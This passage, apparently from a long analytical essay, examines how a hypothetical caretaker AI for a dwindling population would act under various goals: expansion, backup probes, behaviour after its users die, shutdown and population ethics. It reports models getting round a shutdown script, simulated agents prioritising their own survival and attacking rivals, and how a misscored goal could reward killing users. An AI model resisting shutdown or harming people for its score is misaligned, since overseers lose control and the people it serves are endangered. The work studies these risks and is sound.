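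This calculation applies to the total goal, and to the engagement goal if people's daily hours of use stay the same. Under the average goal, a day scores the same whether ten million contented people are alive or only one, so the caretaker cares about when the last user dies. Removing the hazard postpones that date by an average of two days. Under the minimum-standard goal, the value of removing the hazard is undefined until the goal's makers decide how to score a day without users.

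### Longer lives

A caretaker can lower d by preventing deaths or encouraging births. Under the existing-users goal, only preventing deaths lowers d, because people born later don't count.

Suppose the caretaker cures ageing and most diseases, and each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of dying in an accident. If nobody has children, d is 0.0001. The ten million people alive today can then expect a total of 100 billion user-years, about 150 times as many as before. Slower decline also raises the value of removing the 1-in-100-million hazard, as the table shows.

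| Rate of decline per year | Expected user-years without the hazard | User-years gained by removing the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0152 | 656 million | 430 |
| 0.001 | 10 billion | 100,000 |
| 0.0001 | 100 billion | 10 million |
| 0.000001 | 10 trillion | 99 billion |

The exact gain is nh / (d(d + h)). As long as d is much larger than h, this is close to nh/d², so slowing the decline tenfold makes protection about a hundred times more valuable. Medicine is therefore a much better use of resources at first, but as it slows the decline, distant dangers start to matter again.

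A lower death rate also makes distant outposts useful. If the annual death rate d is 0.0001, the last of the ten million users would die after about 160,000 years. An outpost 80,000 light-years away, a distance that covers most of the galaxy, could still protect somebody. A caretaker that began with a modest medical programme could end up with nearly the ambitions that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

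### What expansion would take

Even without longer lives, a maximiser would accept a gain of 430 user-years if doing so required no sacrifice. The energy and materials it would need may be surprisingly small. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how a civilisation could send self-copying machines to every reachable galaxy, using technology they consider compatible with known physics.

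Their plan begins with a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Robots mine the planet and launch the material into orbit around the Sun, where it becomes mirrors and power plants that supply energy for more mining. If processing the material and putting it in place takes five years, the robots use up all of Mercury in about 31 years. The mirrors then power electromagnetic launchers.

Each probe carries a rocket to slow it down on arrival and a 30-gram machine that can build copies of itself. With fusion rockets, the probe weighs 15 tonnes and leaves at 80 per cent of the speed of light. The mirrors would need six hours to collect enough energy to send two probes to each of 762 million galaxies, even though they turn only a third of the Sun's output into useful power.

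This estimate depends heavily on the small payload. With a 500-tonne payload, based on a cautious design from 1980, the same programme would take 11,400 years. Armstrong and Sandberg regard their assumptions about intergalactic dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of the plan. Ten times as much large dust could make it difficult to get beyond our own group of galaxies.

A caretaker with 1,060 years left has no use for other galaxies, but it might want to reach nearby stars. One of Armstrong and Sandberg's slower probes, weighing 35 tonnes and travelling at half the speed of light, carries about 4.9 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy. The 100 terawatts that supplied ten billion users would provide this energy in 56 days. A caretaker whose power supply had fallen to a gigawatt would need over 15,000 years. If it wants fast probes, it has to launch them early, keep power stations that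 its users no longer need, or build new ones.

Armstrong and Sandberg also give reasons why a civilisation would want to expand. Some involve factions that want to settle space or escape their rulers, and these matter less when one AI is in charge. Others would apply to a caretaker. A nearby supernova could destroy a civilisation that occupies only a few stars. A civilisation might also be happy to leave the universe empty but fear that another would take it. Since others could have the same fear, Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that the safest choice is to expand first, especially when doing so takes little energy. This argument is strong for an agent with a permanent interest in the universe, but much weaker for a caretaker whose last user will die before a rival could use a distant galaxy.

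### Sleeping until the universe is colder

Even an AI that planned to do almost nothing might first collect a great deal of resources. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that advanced civilisations might aestivate, which means sleeping through a hot season. Erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. As the universe cools, the same energy allows more computing, eventually up to 10³⁰ times as much. A civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible might therefore wait more than a trillion years before using its energy.

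It would have to secure the energy before waiting, because latecomers could otherwise take it. Sandberg and colleagues expect a waiting civilisation to expand early and leave machines to stop both outsiders and its own impatient members from wasting the resources.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the reason for waiting. A computer has to put the disorder from its erased bits somewhere, but that doesn't have to be the background radiation of space. The universe is full of matter that is not yet in equilibrium and can absorb disorder just as well now as later. Until a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has brought it to equilibrium, it gains nothing by waiting. Bennett and colleagues add that the falling background temperature gives it a further incentive to take control of matter, even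 matter that seems useless. If they are right, the case for sleeping fails and the case for acquiring resources gets stronger, at least for an agent that wants unlimited computing.

A caretaker might want to sleep if its users could sleep too, perhaps as software that it could pause. Their numbers would stop falling while they slept, so distant dangers would matter a great deal. If disasters on the scale of a mass extinction continued at the Earth's past rate, the caretaker would have to get its users through about 14,000 of them over 1.4 trillion years. It would also have to move its users away from the dying Sun.

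A sleeping population might not need much energy when it woke. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the Earth's mass, converted to energy in the cold future, could power more computing than the observable universe could today. They accept that civilisations with bounded goals might therefore wait at home, but consider this risky because other civilisations may be expanding.

### Reasons to stay at home

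Expansion could attract the attention it was meant to protect against. The guards that Sandberg and colleagues imagine might forbid younger civilisations to launch self-copying probes. In their rough model of interstellar war, a large civilisation may do better to overlook a small one than to attack it. If such guards exist, a caretaker that stays on one planet may be safer than one that starts to spread.

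Armstrong and Sandberg think that hiding an expansion would be only slightly harder than carrying it out openly, because the probes are light and give off a recognisable signal only briefly as they slow down. But their argument is mainly about hiding from astronomers like us, who have watched the sky for a short time from far away. Hiding from machines stationed nearby to look for probes would be much harder.

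Distant copies of the caretaker might also develop different goals. In an interview published by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, the guest expects people to spread too far apart to coordinate, and suggests settling some things for all descendants before that happens. A caretaker would face the same problem. If it sent a question to an outpost 100 light-years away, it would wait at least 200 years for an answer, and by then its user population would have fallen to about a twentieth of its earlier size.

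Armstrong and Sandberg expect less drift if probes fly directly to their destinations, because this requires only about two rounds of copying. If each round has a 1 per cent chance of changing the goal, a copy has a 98 per cent chance of keeping the original goal after two rounds and a 37 per cent chance after a hundred. Sending many probes is still risky, even if they fly directly. If each of 10,000 probes has a one-in-a-million chance of turning against the caretaker, the chance that at least one does is about 1 per cent.

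That would be far too dangerous for the declining population. Suppose expansion removes a hazard h but carries a one-off probability p of killing every user. It raises expected user-years only if:

p < h / (d + h)

With a hazard of 1 in 100 million and d at 0.0152, the limit is about 1 in 1.5 million. It rises to 1 in 10,000 when d is 0.0001, since people with long futures have more to gain from removing the hazard. Even then, a 1 per cent risk would be a hundred times the limit. The caretaker could accept it only if expansion removed a much larger danger, such as a known rival. The energy estimates leave out this risk, which might well be the main reason not to expand.

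Vallstrom (2026) argues in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* that advanced societies would have little incentive to colonise whole galaxies because extra resources and safeguards bring diminishing returns. As with the equipment for checking on users, small returns would stop a maximiser from adding more only if each addition risked something it values. Vallstrom adds that evolution favours cooperation as societies grow richer, so they would want a good reason before disturbing a galaxy, but a caretaker without competitors may never have faced that evolutionary pressure.

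Backups can also protect something for a very long time without much matter. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, consider an object with a fixed chance μ of being destroyed in each period. If N copies face independent risks, the chance of losing them all in one period is μᴺ. Sandberg and Armstrong prove that if the owner replaces lost copies, the number of copies need only grow with the logarithm of time for the object to have some chance of surviving indefinitely.

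For example, if each copy has a 1 in 100 chance of destruction per century, two copies would be enough after 10,000 years and six after 100 million. This weakens the argument for gathering matter everywhere, because even an endless task may need only a handful of well-separated stores. Sandberg and Armstrong expect the main danger to come from events that destroy every copy at once. Examples would be a rival hunting down all the copies or a design fault that they shared. Extra copies wouldn't help against the fault, though a stronger defence might help against the rival.

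If a caretaker moves half of its users to another star where the danger is the same, each user's risk and the expected number of user-years stay the same, but everyone is less likely to die together. This helps under the average goal, which needs at least one contented user. It may do harm under the minimum-standard goal, because an accident at either settlement could push somebody below the standard. A stored copy that could replace a dead user would protect more, provided the goal counted the copy as the same person.

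### Small probes as backups

In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Sergey Ivliev argues that a civilisation could get the benefits of backups without expanding conspicuously. Ivliev proposes seed probes of about 10 kilograms that travel at 1 per cent of the speed of light. They would carry archives, genomes or embryos, and equipment for limited manufacturing. They could lie dormant for long periods, send few messages and use little local material, so they would give off little waste heat.

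A probe of this kind needs 4.5 × 10¹³ joules of kinetic energy, or 12.5 gigawatt-hours. Ten million users at 10 kilowatts each use that much in seven and a half minutes. Even the caretaker with one gigawatt left could supply it in half a day. Launching one probe a year for 10,000 years would send one to every target within 100 light-years.

Ivliev states the case for doing so as an inequality:

pV > c

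Here p is the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that destroys a civilisation confined to one place. V is the value the civilisation puts on its own survival and on preserving its knowledge and biological heritage, and c is the share of its energy budget that the probes would use. Ivliev argues that because c is tiny, even a small risk justifies some backups. The inequality works only if V and c are on the same scale, and it assumes that a probe would save what the civilisation values. It also leaves out any danger the probes might create.

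Because of that danger, Ivliev rules out unlimited copying. Each successful probe would build only two or three more, under local checks, and the civilisation could order any of them to stop. Even so, there could be between a million and a billion sites within a few million years. An order to stop would take decades or centuries to reach even the nearer ones, and would work only on machines that still obeyed. A caretaker could avoid most of this risk by sending probes that can't copy themselves, which Ivliev also allows.

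These probes also have a more basic problem for a caretaker, because they don't carry its users. At 1 per cent of the speed of light, a probe would take about 420 years to reach the nearest star. By then, the ten million users left behind would have dwindled to about 17,000, and the probe's arrival would make them no safer. An archive has no wellbeing and spends no hours in simulated worlds, so it adds nothing to any of the five goals. Embryos would never count under the existing-users goal, and would count under the total goal only if machines raised them at the destination. A caretaker would have reason to send Ivliev's probes mainly if its makers had also asked it to preserve their species or their knowledge.

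## What would it do once its users are gone?

When the last user dies, the power stations and repair robots will still be working, but nobody will need them. Dougan, who regards machines as mere tools, expects them to "cease to operate" at that point.

### Whether machines stop when nobody needs them

Dougan's prediction has two premises: machines will never become conscious, and machines without consciousness do nothing on their own account. The second is already false of simple devices such as a thermostat, which will heat an empty house until the fuel runs out. A capable AI would plan much further ahead, but planning doesn't obviously require experience either. A planner has to represent its surroundings, predict the results of possible actions and choose one, and engineers can test for all of this without knowing whether the system feels anything. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applies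 the same reasoning to situational awareness, an AI's ability to recognise facts about itself and its circumstances. An unconscious system could notice whether anyone was monitoring it and plan accordingly. Bostrom allows that a highly intelligent system could be so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to human beliefs or desires, and could still pursue any given goal.

Consciousness wouldn't necessarily make machines expand, either. The users in this scenario are conscious, and they spend their lives in simulated worlds.

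Dougan supports his first premise by arguing that if machines could become conscious, some would have colonised the galaxy by now, and we would see them. We see none. But he also uses the premise to explain why we see none, so their absence can't count as separate support for his explanation. It fits just as well with the possibility that no other civilisation has ever built an AI. To favour his own explanation, Dougan would need other evidence about machine consciousness, and he offers none.

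### The score of an empty world

We can better predict what a caretaker would do by working out how a day without users would score under its goal. The table covers the case where the caretaker knows that everyone is dead and that new users are impossible.

| Goal | Score of an empty day | What the caretaker's choices can change |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 0 | Nothing |
| Average | Undefined (0 divided by 0) | Nothing, once the makers set a fixed score for empty days |
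| Existing-users | 0 | Nothing, and new people wouldn't help because the list is closed |
| Minimum-standard | 1 | Nothing |
| Engagement | 0 | Nothing |

Once there are no users, the minimum-standard goal scores 1 because no user is below the standard.

Giving an empty world a perfect score could give the caretaker a reason to kill people who are still alive. Suppose it is 99.9 per cent confident each day that everyone will be above the standard. A day with people then has an expected score of 0.999, and a day without them is certain to score 1. If the caretaker killed everyone painlessly and scored 0 that day, it would make up the loss in under three years. Its makers could prevent this by giving empty days a score of 0, and the caretaker would then have a strong reason to keep at least one person alive and well.

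The average goal needs a similar decision, because the average over no users is zero divided by zero. In the arithmetic computers normally use for fractions, the result is a marker meaning "not a number", and testing whether this marker is greater than anything else always gives false. A program that changes its plan only when it finds a higher score would therefore keep whatever plan it had when the last user died. If the makers score a day with no users as 0, every plan gets the same score, as under the total goal.

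### Why a tie is not an off switch

Once no users are left, every option has the same expected utility, so a maximiser has no reason to prefer switching off to sweeping the streets or dismantling the nearest moon.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) examines how an ideal agent would regard its own death. It shows that death is equivalent to receiving a reward of zero for ever. An agent that knows how its environment works will therefore avoid certain death if its rewards are never negative, and seek it if they are always negative. These results assume that at least one available action has a value other than zero. The paper leaves out the case where every action is worth zero, remarking that the agent then has no interesting decision to make. Once its users were gone, a caretaker with the total goal would be in that position for as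 long as it lasted.

A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley has a similar gap. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes its setting, where an agent can prevent somebody from pressing its off button, leave the button alone, or press it. Under six assumptions about rational choice, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects from staying on will prevent somebody from pressing the button, and one that prefers the outcome it expects from shutdown will press the button itself. An empty caretaker has neither preference, so the theorem doesn't predict what it will do.

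Its behaviour then depends on how its program handles ties, which its programmers may never have thought about. If it keeps its current plan unless it finds a better one, the robots go on sweeping. If it takes the first option on a list, what it does depends on the order of the list.

Suppose instead that each hour the AI picks at random from 1,000 actions, one of which switches it off permanently. It would take about six weeks on average to pick that one. But if another action launches a self-copying probe, there is an even chance that the AI launches the probe before it switches itself off. It could then start to settle the galaxy by accident, even though it has no goal that requires the galaxy's resources.

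The small penalty for taking more than care requires could restrain a caretaker with living users, and it would also break this tie. With nobody to care for, any use of power incurs the penalty, so switching off becomes the best option. This works only if the caretaker has no remaining use for the power.

### What could keep it running

The caretaker might doubt that everyone is dead. Suppose it sees a one-in-a-million chance that somebody is alive in a district its records list as empty. This person will soon die without help, but with help could live another 40 years at a wellbeing of 0.9. Those years are worth about 13,140 points under the total goal, so the chance of saving the person is worth at most 0.013 points. Because every other plan is worth nothing, a maximiser would still put all its machines into the search.

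The caretaker would search as hard for this one-in-a-million survivor as for a user it knew to be lost. The survivor is the only person the machines could injure, so the low probability that the person exists reduces the expected benefit of finding them and the expected harm of an accident in the same proportion. Like Bostrom's paperclip maker, the caretaker would continue until another plan had a higher expected utility, which may never happen in an empty city.

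If users had ordinary lifespans, a caretaker with the existing-users goal could stop searching for survivors about 120 years after the last known birth. Anyone still alive would have been born later in a hidden community, and so wouldn't count under that goal. If the caretaker had cured ageing, the doubt about whether any users survived would last much longer.

Frozen bodies would give the caretaker a more lasting reason to continue. Suppose a thousand people were frozen, and the caretaker puts the chance that research will revive them at one in a million. If each could then live 40 years at 0.9 points a day, the research is worth up to 13 points, a thousand times as much as the search for one survivor. The existing-users goal could also support this research, if the frozen people were on the list and a revived person counted as the same person who was frozen.

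The frozen bodies would also remain available for as long as the freezers had power, so the research could continue for that long. A caretaker might want more computers for this research than it wanted when its users were alive and their needs were nearly met. The exception is a caretaker with the minimum-standard goal, which would leave the users frozen if a day with no users already scores 1, because reviving them could only lower the score.

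An actual caretaker would probably also contain many programs that follow standing orders without checking them against the overall goal. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes a present-day example, a language-model agent that starts an unsupervised session when its user has been away for more than 30 minutes. The same trigger would apply if the user had died. The agent picks its own task from built-in routines for patrolling and self-improvement, within a policy that allows inspections, reports, new tools and reversible maintenance but forbids payments, publishing and destructive changes. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes a more autonomous agent that sets its own tasks and can continue projects with no fixed end.

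An AI can learn to pursue a means for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a learner that confuses reward, which it gets for reaching a goal, with value, the reward it can expect from its present position. It then treats steps towards the goal as rewarding in themselves. A learner that is meant to shut down might therefore keep collecting these false rewards for preparing to shut down, and never do it. A caretaker AI would have learned from experience that power stations have to be working before users are content. If it made the same mistake, it could go on valuing the power stations after the users had gone, whereas an ideal agent would stop because they no longer served its goal.

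Some evidence suggests that current language models keep going when shutdown would interrupt their work. Thorstad reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models got round the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Thorstad finds this unsurprising, because the models had been told to finish a task and had no indication that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. Google DeepMind researchers later found that the resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions explained how to comply or why the shutdown was happening. A clear order may therefore be enough to stop a model, but nobody would be left to give one in an empty civilisation.

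In a simulation by Masumori and Ikegami, which *OpenLife* (2026) cites, language-model agents that were short of resources sometimes put their own survival ahead of their assigned task, and even attacked competitors. This bears less directly on the case because a caretaker with a whole civilisation's power supply and no rivals wouldn't be under that pressure.

### An AI whose goal is to stop

Makers could avoid relying on ties by giving an AI a positive reason to switch off. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. To get useful work from one, people would put obstacles between it and its off button, then remove them once it had completed its tasks. For example, they might lock the button in a safe that the AI could open by itself only if it learned to break codes. If it ever did, it would switch itself off without harming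 anybody.

An AI whose goal is to shut down avoids most of the endless checking that a paperclip-making AI might do. Goldstein and Robinson point out that it can't keep checking that it has succeeded once it has shut down. It also can't wrongly believe that it has shut down, because it would have to be running to believe anything.

An AI that wanted to shut down could still cause trouble beforehand. If it wanted only a temporary shutdown, it might first build defences so that nobody could disable it permanently while it was off. If it regarded every copy of itself as part of itself, it might try to destroy them all, along with much of their surroundings. It might also build helper systems that lacked the shutdown goal. Goldstein and Robinson think it would have good reasons to make its helpers safe, since it would face the same risks from them as people face from AI. A caretaker AI, though,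 could leave thousands of helpers running because nothing in its goal required it to switch them off.

A shutdown-seeking design doesn't suit a caretaker with living users. If the AI controlled its civilisation's infrastructure, it could switch itself off on the first day, and everyone who relied on it would lose their food and medicine. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, worries that people might depend on such an AI for years before it found a way to switch itself off.

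A conditional bonus would fit the case better. Suppose the makers add 0.01 to the total goal for each day on which the caretaker is off and no user is alive. One living user at 0.9 adds 90 times as much, so the caretaker has no reason to hurry anyone's death. Once it believes that everyone has died, it gives up 0.01 for each further day it searches. If a survivor is worth 13,140 points, it should search for another day only if the chance of finding one that day is above about 1 in 1.3 million, so it would eventually stop.

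The bonus would also give it a reason to make sure nothing ever switched it on again. It could simply wipe its own program, but a maximiser might want guards as well.

### Decay and drift

If the caretaker keeps running but doesn't maintain itself, its equipment will soon fail and it will stop anyway. Suppose a power station depends on 100 parts, each of which lasts 50 years on average, and breaks down when any one fails. If failures come at random, the station will run for about six months on average without repairs.

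Repair robots could keep the AI running for much longer, but they would also have to build their own replacements. If each robot lasts 50 years and builds an average of 0.9 successors, a million robots will dwindle to about 5,000 in 2,500 years. They would eventually die out for the same reason as the users, because each generation would be smaller than the last. With slightly more than one successor each, they could last as long as they had materials and energy.

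Errors in the caretaker's program are easier to prevent. Suppose the program has 10¹⁵ bits, each with a one-in-a-trillion chance of flipping per year. A single copy would pick up about a thousand errors a year. Now suppose the caretaker keeps three copies, compares them every year and corrects any bit on which one copy disagrees with the other two. An error would get through only if two copies failed at the same bit in the same year, which would happen about once in 300 million years if failures were independent. A fault in the comparison software could corrupt all three copies much sooner.

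Bostrom argues that nearly any agent has a reason to protect its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. He considers this even more fundamental than survival for software, which can move to new hardware or copy itself. But his argument assumes that keeping the goal can still make a difference. If every possible future scores 0 by the caretaker's goal, the caretaker loses nothing by letting that goal change. The doubts that would keep it searching for survivors would also give it a reason to protect its goal, since it would need that goal if it found anyone.

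Even then, the AI might not keep its whole goal. Bostrom lists several situations in which an agent would deliberately change its goals. In one, part of a goal takes more storage or computing than it is worth, given how unlikely that part is to matter. A caretaker AI searching for one adult survivor might delete its detailed standards for schooling to make room for better search software.

Protecting a goal also preserves any mistakes in it. A caretaker that learned about wellbeing from its users' reactions could correct itself while they were alive, because a bad adjustment would lead to complaints or illness. After the last user died, it could not tell a good adjustment from a bad one. If it stopped learning, its idea of wellbeing would keep any errors it already had. If it went on learning from old records and its own predictions, that idea could become very different from anything its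 users would have recognised, and its internal tests might change along with it.

Most changes of this kind would make no difference to an empty world. But if the caretaker developed a goal that didn't involve users, such as getting the greatest possible output from its power stations, it would again have a reason to acquire resources, with no users' interests to restrain it. If the machines copied themselves, selection would favour such changes, because a copy that happened to want more copies would leave more of them than one that switched itself off. How likely such a change is depends on how well the caretaker guards against errors, and nobody has observed a learning system that ran for centuries without people.

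### Language models without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) briefly observed how current AI systems behave without an assigned task. He ran six language models three times each, for ten cycles per run. The instructions told each model that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. It could store notes in a permanent memory and send messages to a human operator, who replied but rarely started a conversation. Its final response in each cycle became a private note to itself for the next one.

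In seven of the 18 runs, the models gave themselves projects. In one, OpenAI's o3 invented a routing method based on ant colonies, in which "negative pheromones" repel the ants from bad paths. It then wrote a program to test the method and checked the code for errors, though it couldn't run it. In four runs, the models experimented on themselves. A Gemini model predicted what it would do first in the next cycle and was wrong. In the other seven runs, the models turned to philosophy, mostly about their own nature. GPT-5 and o3 chose projects every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 always chose philosophy.

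No model asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session ended. This is mildly reassuring, since the models could have asked the operator for either. But they had no tools for acquiring anything, and ten cycles is a short time. The study also can't show whether a model without a task would stop, because the software restarted the model after every response. The instructions also described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose proactively what to explore.

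*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) placed agents running on ten models in four simulated public-service offices, including one that planned hospital staffing. The offices' files contained unresolved problems. In 1,800 runs, the instructions were open-ended, such as "Do what you want." Each run could last up to 50 turns, but the agent could end it at any point.

Few agents produced anything, and few of the others chose to stop. In 80.3 per cent of the open-ended runs, the agent wrote no file and carried on until it reached the turn or time limit. In only 2.7 per cent, the agent read at least five of the office's files, wrote nothing and then finished. Kozachek and Srivastava call the first group idle, although these agents kept reading. Across the whole study, including runs with an explicit task, agents spent more than a quarter of all turns rereading files. One Mistral model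 was still doing so at turn 50, when it reopened the file it had read at turn 1. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same instruction, read each file once and finished at turn 9.

In about a third of the open-ended runs, the agent said it needed an instruction but had no way to ask for one. A caretaker without users would be in the same position. The comparison is limited to that point, because the models were mostly small or old by 2026 standards and nothing in their offices changed unless they changed it. They also had no explicit score to maximise, so their restlessness came from training, not from a tie between equally good plans.

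*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an agent's surroundings can keep it working even without a task description. The researchers took situations from the middle of household, science and shopping tasks and replaced the task description with the meaningless text "xxxx". The agents could see what had happened so far, and their instructions allowed them to ask for clarification. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol still acted in 81 per cent of its responses in the household tasks, 37 per cent in the science tasks and 95 per cent in the shopping tasks.

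It did so most often when the situation suggested an obvious next step. In the household setting, it acted in 99.7 per cent of responses when there was such a step, for example after it had picked up an object and carried it to a shelf, compared with 28.9 per cent when it still had to choose an object or a destination. Some of this may have been reasonable guesswork, since the earlier steps suggested what somebody had wanted. A caretaker in an abandoned city would find plenty of similar prompts, such as a dirty street or a worn bearing.

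Training on such tasks seems to strengthen the habit. Liu and colleagues trained seven models on recorded examples and found that, as training went on, the models generally attended less to the task description and more to their current observations. When given a new task for which the recorded action was wrong, models later in training were usually more likely to take that action anyway. A caretaker trained on centuries of routine might likewise continue it with little regard for its purpose. But training can also weaken the habit. With a penalty for ignoring changes in the task, one model's average success rate on unfamiliar tasks rose from 42.5 to 47.6 per cent.

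## Would it create new users or change who counts as one?

A caretaker AI that is running out of users could create more. It might persuade the remaining people to have children, raise children from frozen embryos, or run simulated people. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on how one extra person would affect its score.

Suppose n users have an average wellbeing of a. A newcomer with wellbeing w arrives, spends h hours a day on the caretaker's entertainments and does not affect anyone else.

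| Goal | Change in the day's score | Does it reward the newcomer? |
|---|---|---|
| Total | w | Yes, if w is above 0 |
| Average | (w − a) / (n + 1) | Only if the newcomer is better off than the present average |
| Existing-users | 0 | No |
| Minimum-standard | 0 if w ≥ L, otherwise a fall from 1 to 0 | No |
| Engagement | h | Yes, if h is above 0 |

The total and engagement goals reward every additional user, without limit. An AI maximising either would normally try to keep its population from dying out. The long decline in this story better fits the other three goals, or a caretaker whose makers had forbidden it to interfere with births.

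Under the minimum-standard goal, each new user slightly lowers the expected score, because one more person might fall below the standard. But if the makers score a day without users as 0, a caretaker whose last user is dying can score higher by raising a new one. The same is true under the average goal, even if the new user is less happy. One healthy person, and perhaps a second as a backup, would be enough for either goal.

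### Making people happy or making happy people

The goals differ on newcomers for reasons that philosophers have debated for decades in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) quotes Jan Narveson's slogan for one position: "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people." On this "person-affecting" view, we have duties to existing people but no duty to create more, however happy they would be.

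The existing-users goal is a strict version of the same idea. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a strict version would give us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. A caretaker with this goal might neglect its users' children. If a couple on the list have a daughter, her hunger affects the score only through her parents' distress, and stops affecting it once they die.

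The total view treats a happy new life as a gain like any other. Derek Parfit showed that it leads to what he called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. A caretaker with the total goal could produce such a population just by dividing its supplies among more users. If a user with r units has wellbeing w = r / (1 + r), and n users divide R units equally, their total wellbeing is nR / (n + R). The table shows the results for R = 900.

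| Users | Units each | Wellbeing each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 900 | 1 | 0.5 | 450 |
| 9,000 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 818 |
| 90,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 891 |

The total keeps rising as the caretaker spreads the same supplies more thinly. Part of the trouble is that the caretaker's scale sets zero at the worst possible life, while philosophers usually set it at a life that is neither good nor bad overall. The total goal therefore rewards creating miserable people, which is worse than anything in Parfit's example.

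Makers could fix this by subtracting a neutral level, say 0.5, from each person's wellbeing before adding up the results. With 900 units, the best population would then be about 373 people with a wellbeing of 0.71. This keeps users from having to live on very little, but it doesn't limit their number, because with ten times the supplies the best population would be ten times as large.

Maximising average wellbeing avoids the crowd but has a different fault. If a hundred users are at 0.9, adding a hundred newcomers at 0.85 lowers the average to 0.875, while adding one person in constant torment, at 0, lowers it only to 0.891. A caretaker that had to choose between them would add the tormented person. Philosophers call this kind of result the Sadistic Conclusion, and Eckersley (2019) notes in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that maximising the average is especially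 prone to it.

### No formula avoids every bad result

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that every complete ranking of populations, whatever formula produces it, has to accept at least one of six conclusions that most people find very hard to believe, including the repugnant and sadistic conclusions. Another of his theorems, which Eckersley also describes, uses four conditions that look harmless separately. A caretaker's choices can illustrate this theorem, if 0 now means a neutral life.

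1. A hundred users at 0.9 are at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely better than neutral.
2. Raising those hundred to 0.91 and adding a great many people at 0.01 doesn't make things worse, since the original users gain and the newcomers' lives are slightly good.
3. If there are enough newcomers, giving everybody 0.02 is at least as good as leaving a hundred people at 0.91 and everyone else at 0.01.
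4. Raising everybody from 0.02 to 0.03 is an improvement.

Steps 2 to 4 imply that a huge population at 0.03 is better than the original hundred. But lives at 0.03 are barely better than neutral, so by step 1 that population can't be better.

Each of the caretaker's goals avoids the contradiction because at least one step fails under it. Step 1 fails under the total goal. Step 2 fails under the average and minimum-standard goals, because the newcomers lower the average or fall below the standard. Step 3, in which the original users lose nearly everything, fails under the existing-users goal. Step 4 fails under the engagement goal, which doesn't include wellbeing. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a further theorem with five conditions, along with the remark that such results challenge "the very existence of a satisfactory population ethics".

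Eckersley thinks this is a practical problem for any AI that makes important decisions about who will live and how well, including systems that act without their designers' input. Learning the goal from people's choices wouldn't solve the problem, because people's judgements contain the same conflict. Such learning might also lead an AI towards a person-affecting view by default, since only people who already exist can give it feedback.

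Combining the goals with fixed weights doesn't help either, because the right weights for one population are wrong for another. Suppose the caretaker maximises total wellbeing plus 1,000 times average wellbeing, and all its present users are at 0.9. It would accept a newcomer at 0.6 if it had more than 499 users and refuse them if it had fewer. As the population shrank, the caretaker would become more selective about new users, although nobody had decided that it should.

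Eckersley proposes making the AI uncertain about its goal. The AI could treat some pairs of outcomes as impossible to compare, or estimate the probability that one is better than the other. Eckersley proves that when n conditions form a cycle like the one above, at least one must have a probability of 1/n or more of being violated, which is 25 per cent or more for four conditions. The AI could then act only when one option was clearly more likely to be best, and otherwise ask people to decide.

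That would stop a caretaker from creating a trillion people because of one disputed formula, as long as there was someone to ask. Eckersley also mentions choosing at random or doing nothing. A caretaker that chose at random every day would eventually create the trillion people, and one that did nothing would let the population shrink to zero.

Eckersley conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain goals won't disempower others unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. Eckersley doesn't prove this, and uncertainty could also encourage expansion. Shulman and Bostrom warn that, under some ways of handling moral uncertainty, an agent might use all its resources to create new minds even if it thought another use was probably better.

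Suppose a caretaker gives the existing-users goal a weight of 99 per cent and the total goal a weight of 1 per cent. Raising the lives of a hundred users from 0.9 to a perfect 1 would add 10 to both scores, a weighted gain of 10. Creating a million people with lives at 0.9 would add 900,000 to the total score, a weighted gain of 9,000. Shulman and Bostrom find it more plausible that an uncertain agent should set aside at least some resources for existing people.

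### What it takes to make a user

Encouraging births is the slowest way to gain users. Each child needs willing parents and, like any other user, about 10 kilowatts. Under the total goal, this is well worth the resources, because 80 years at a wellbeing of 0.9 add about 26,000 points.

Under the engagement goal, whether the caretaker would encourage births depends on how much it discounts the future. Suppose raising a child reduces the parents' combined use of its entertainments by eight hours a day for 18 years, and the child uses them for ten hours a day between the ages of 5 and 85. The caretaker loses about 53,000 hours of use and gains 292,000, so it should encourage births. But if each day counts 0.999 times as much as the day before, the loss is worth about 8,000 hours and the gain only 1,600. A discount that makers added to keep the goal bounded would then give the caretaker a reason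 to distract people from having children, much as Miller's Great Temptation does.

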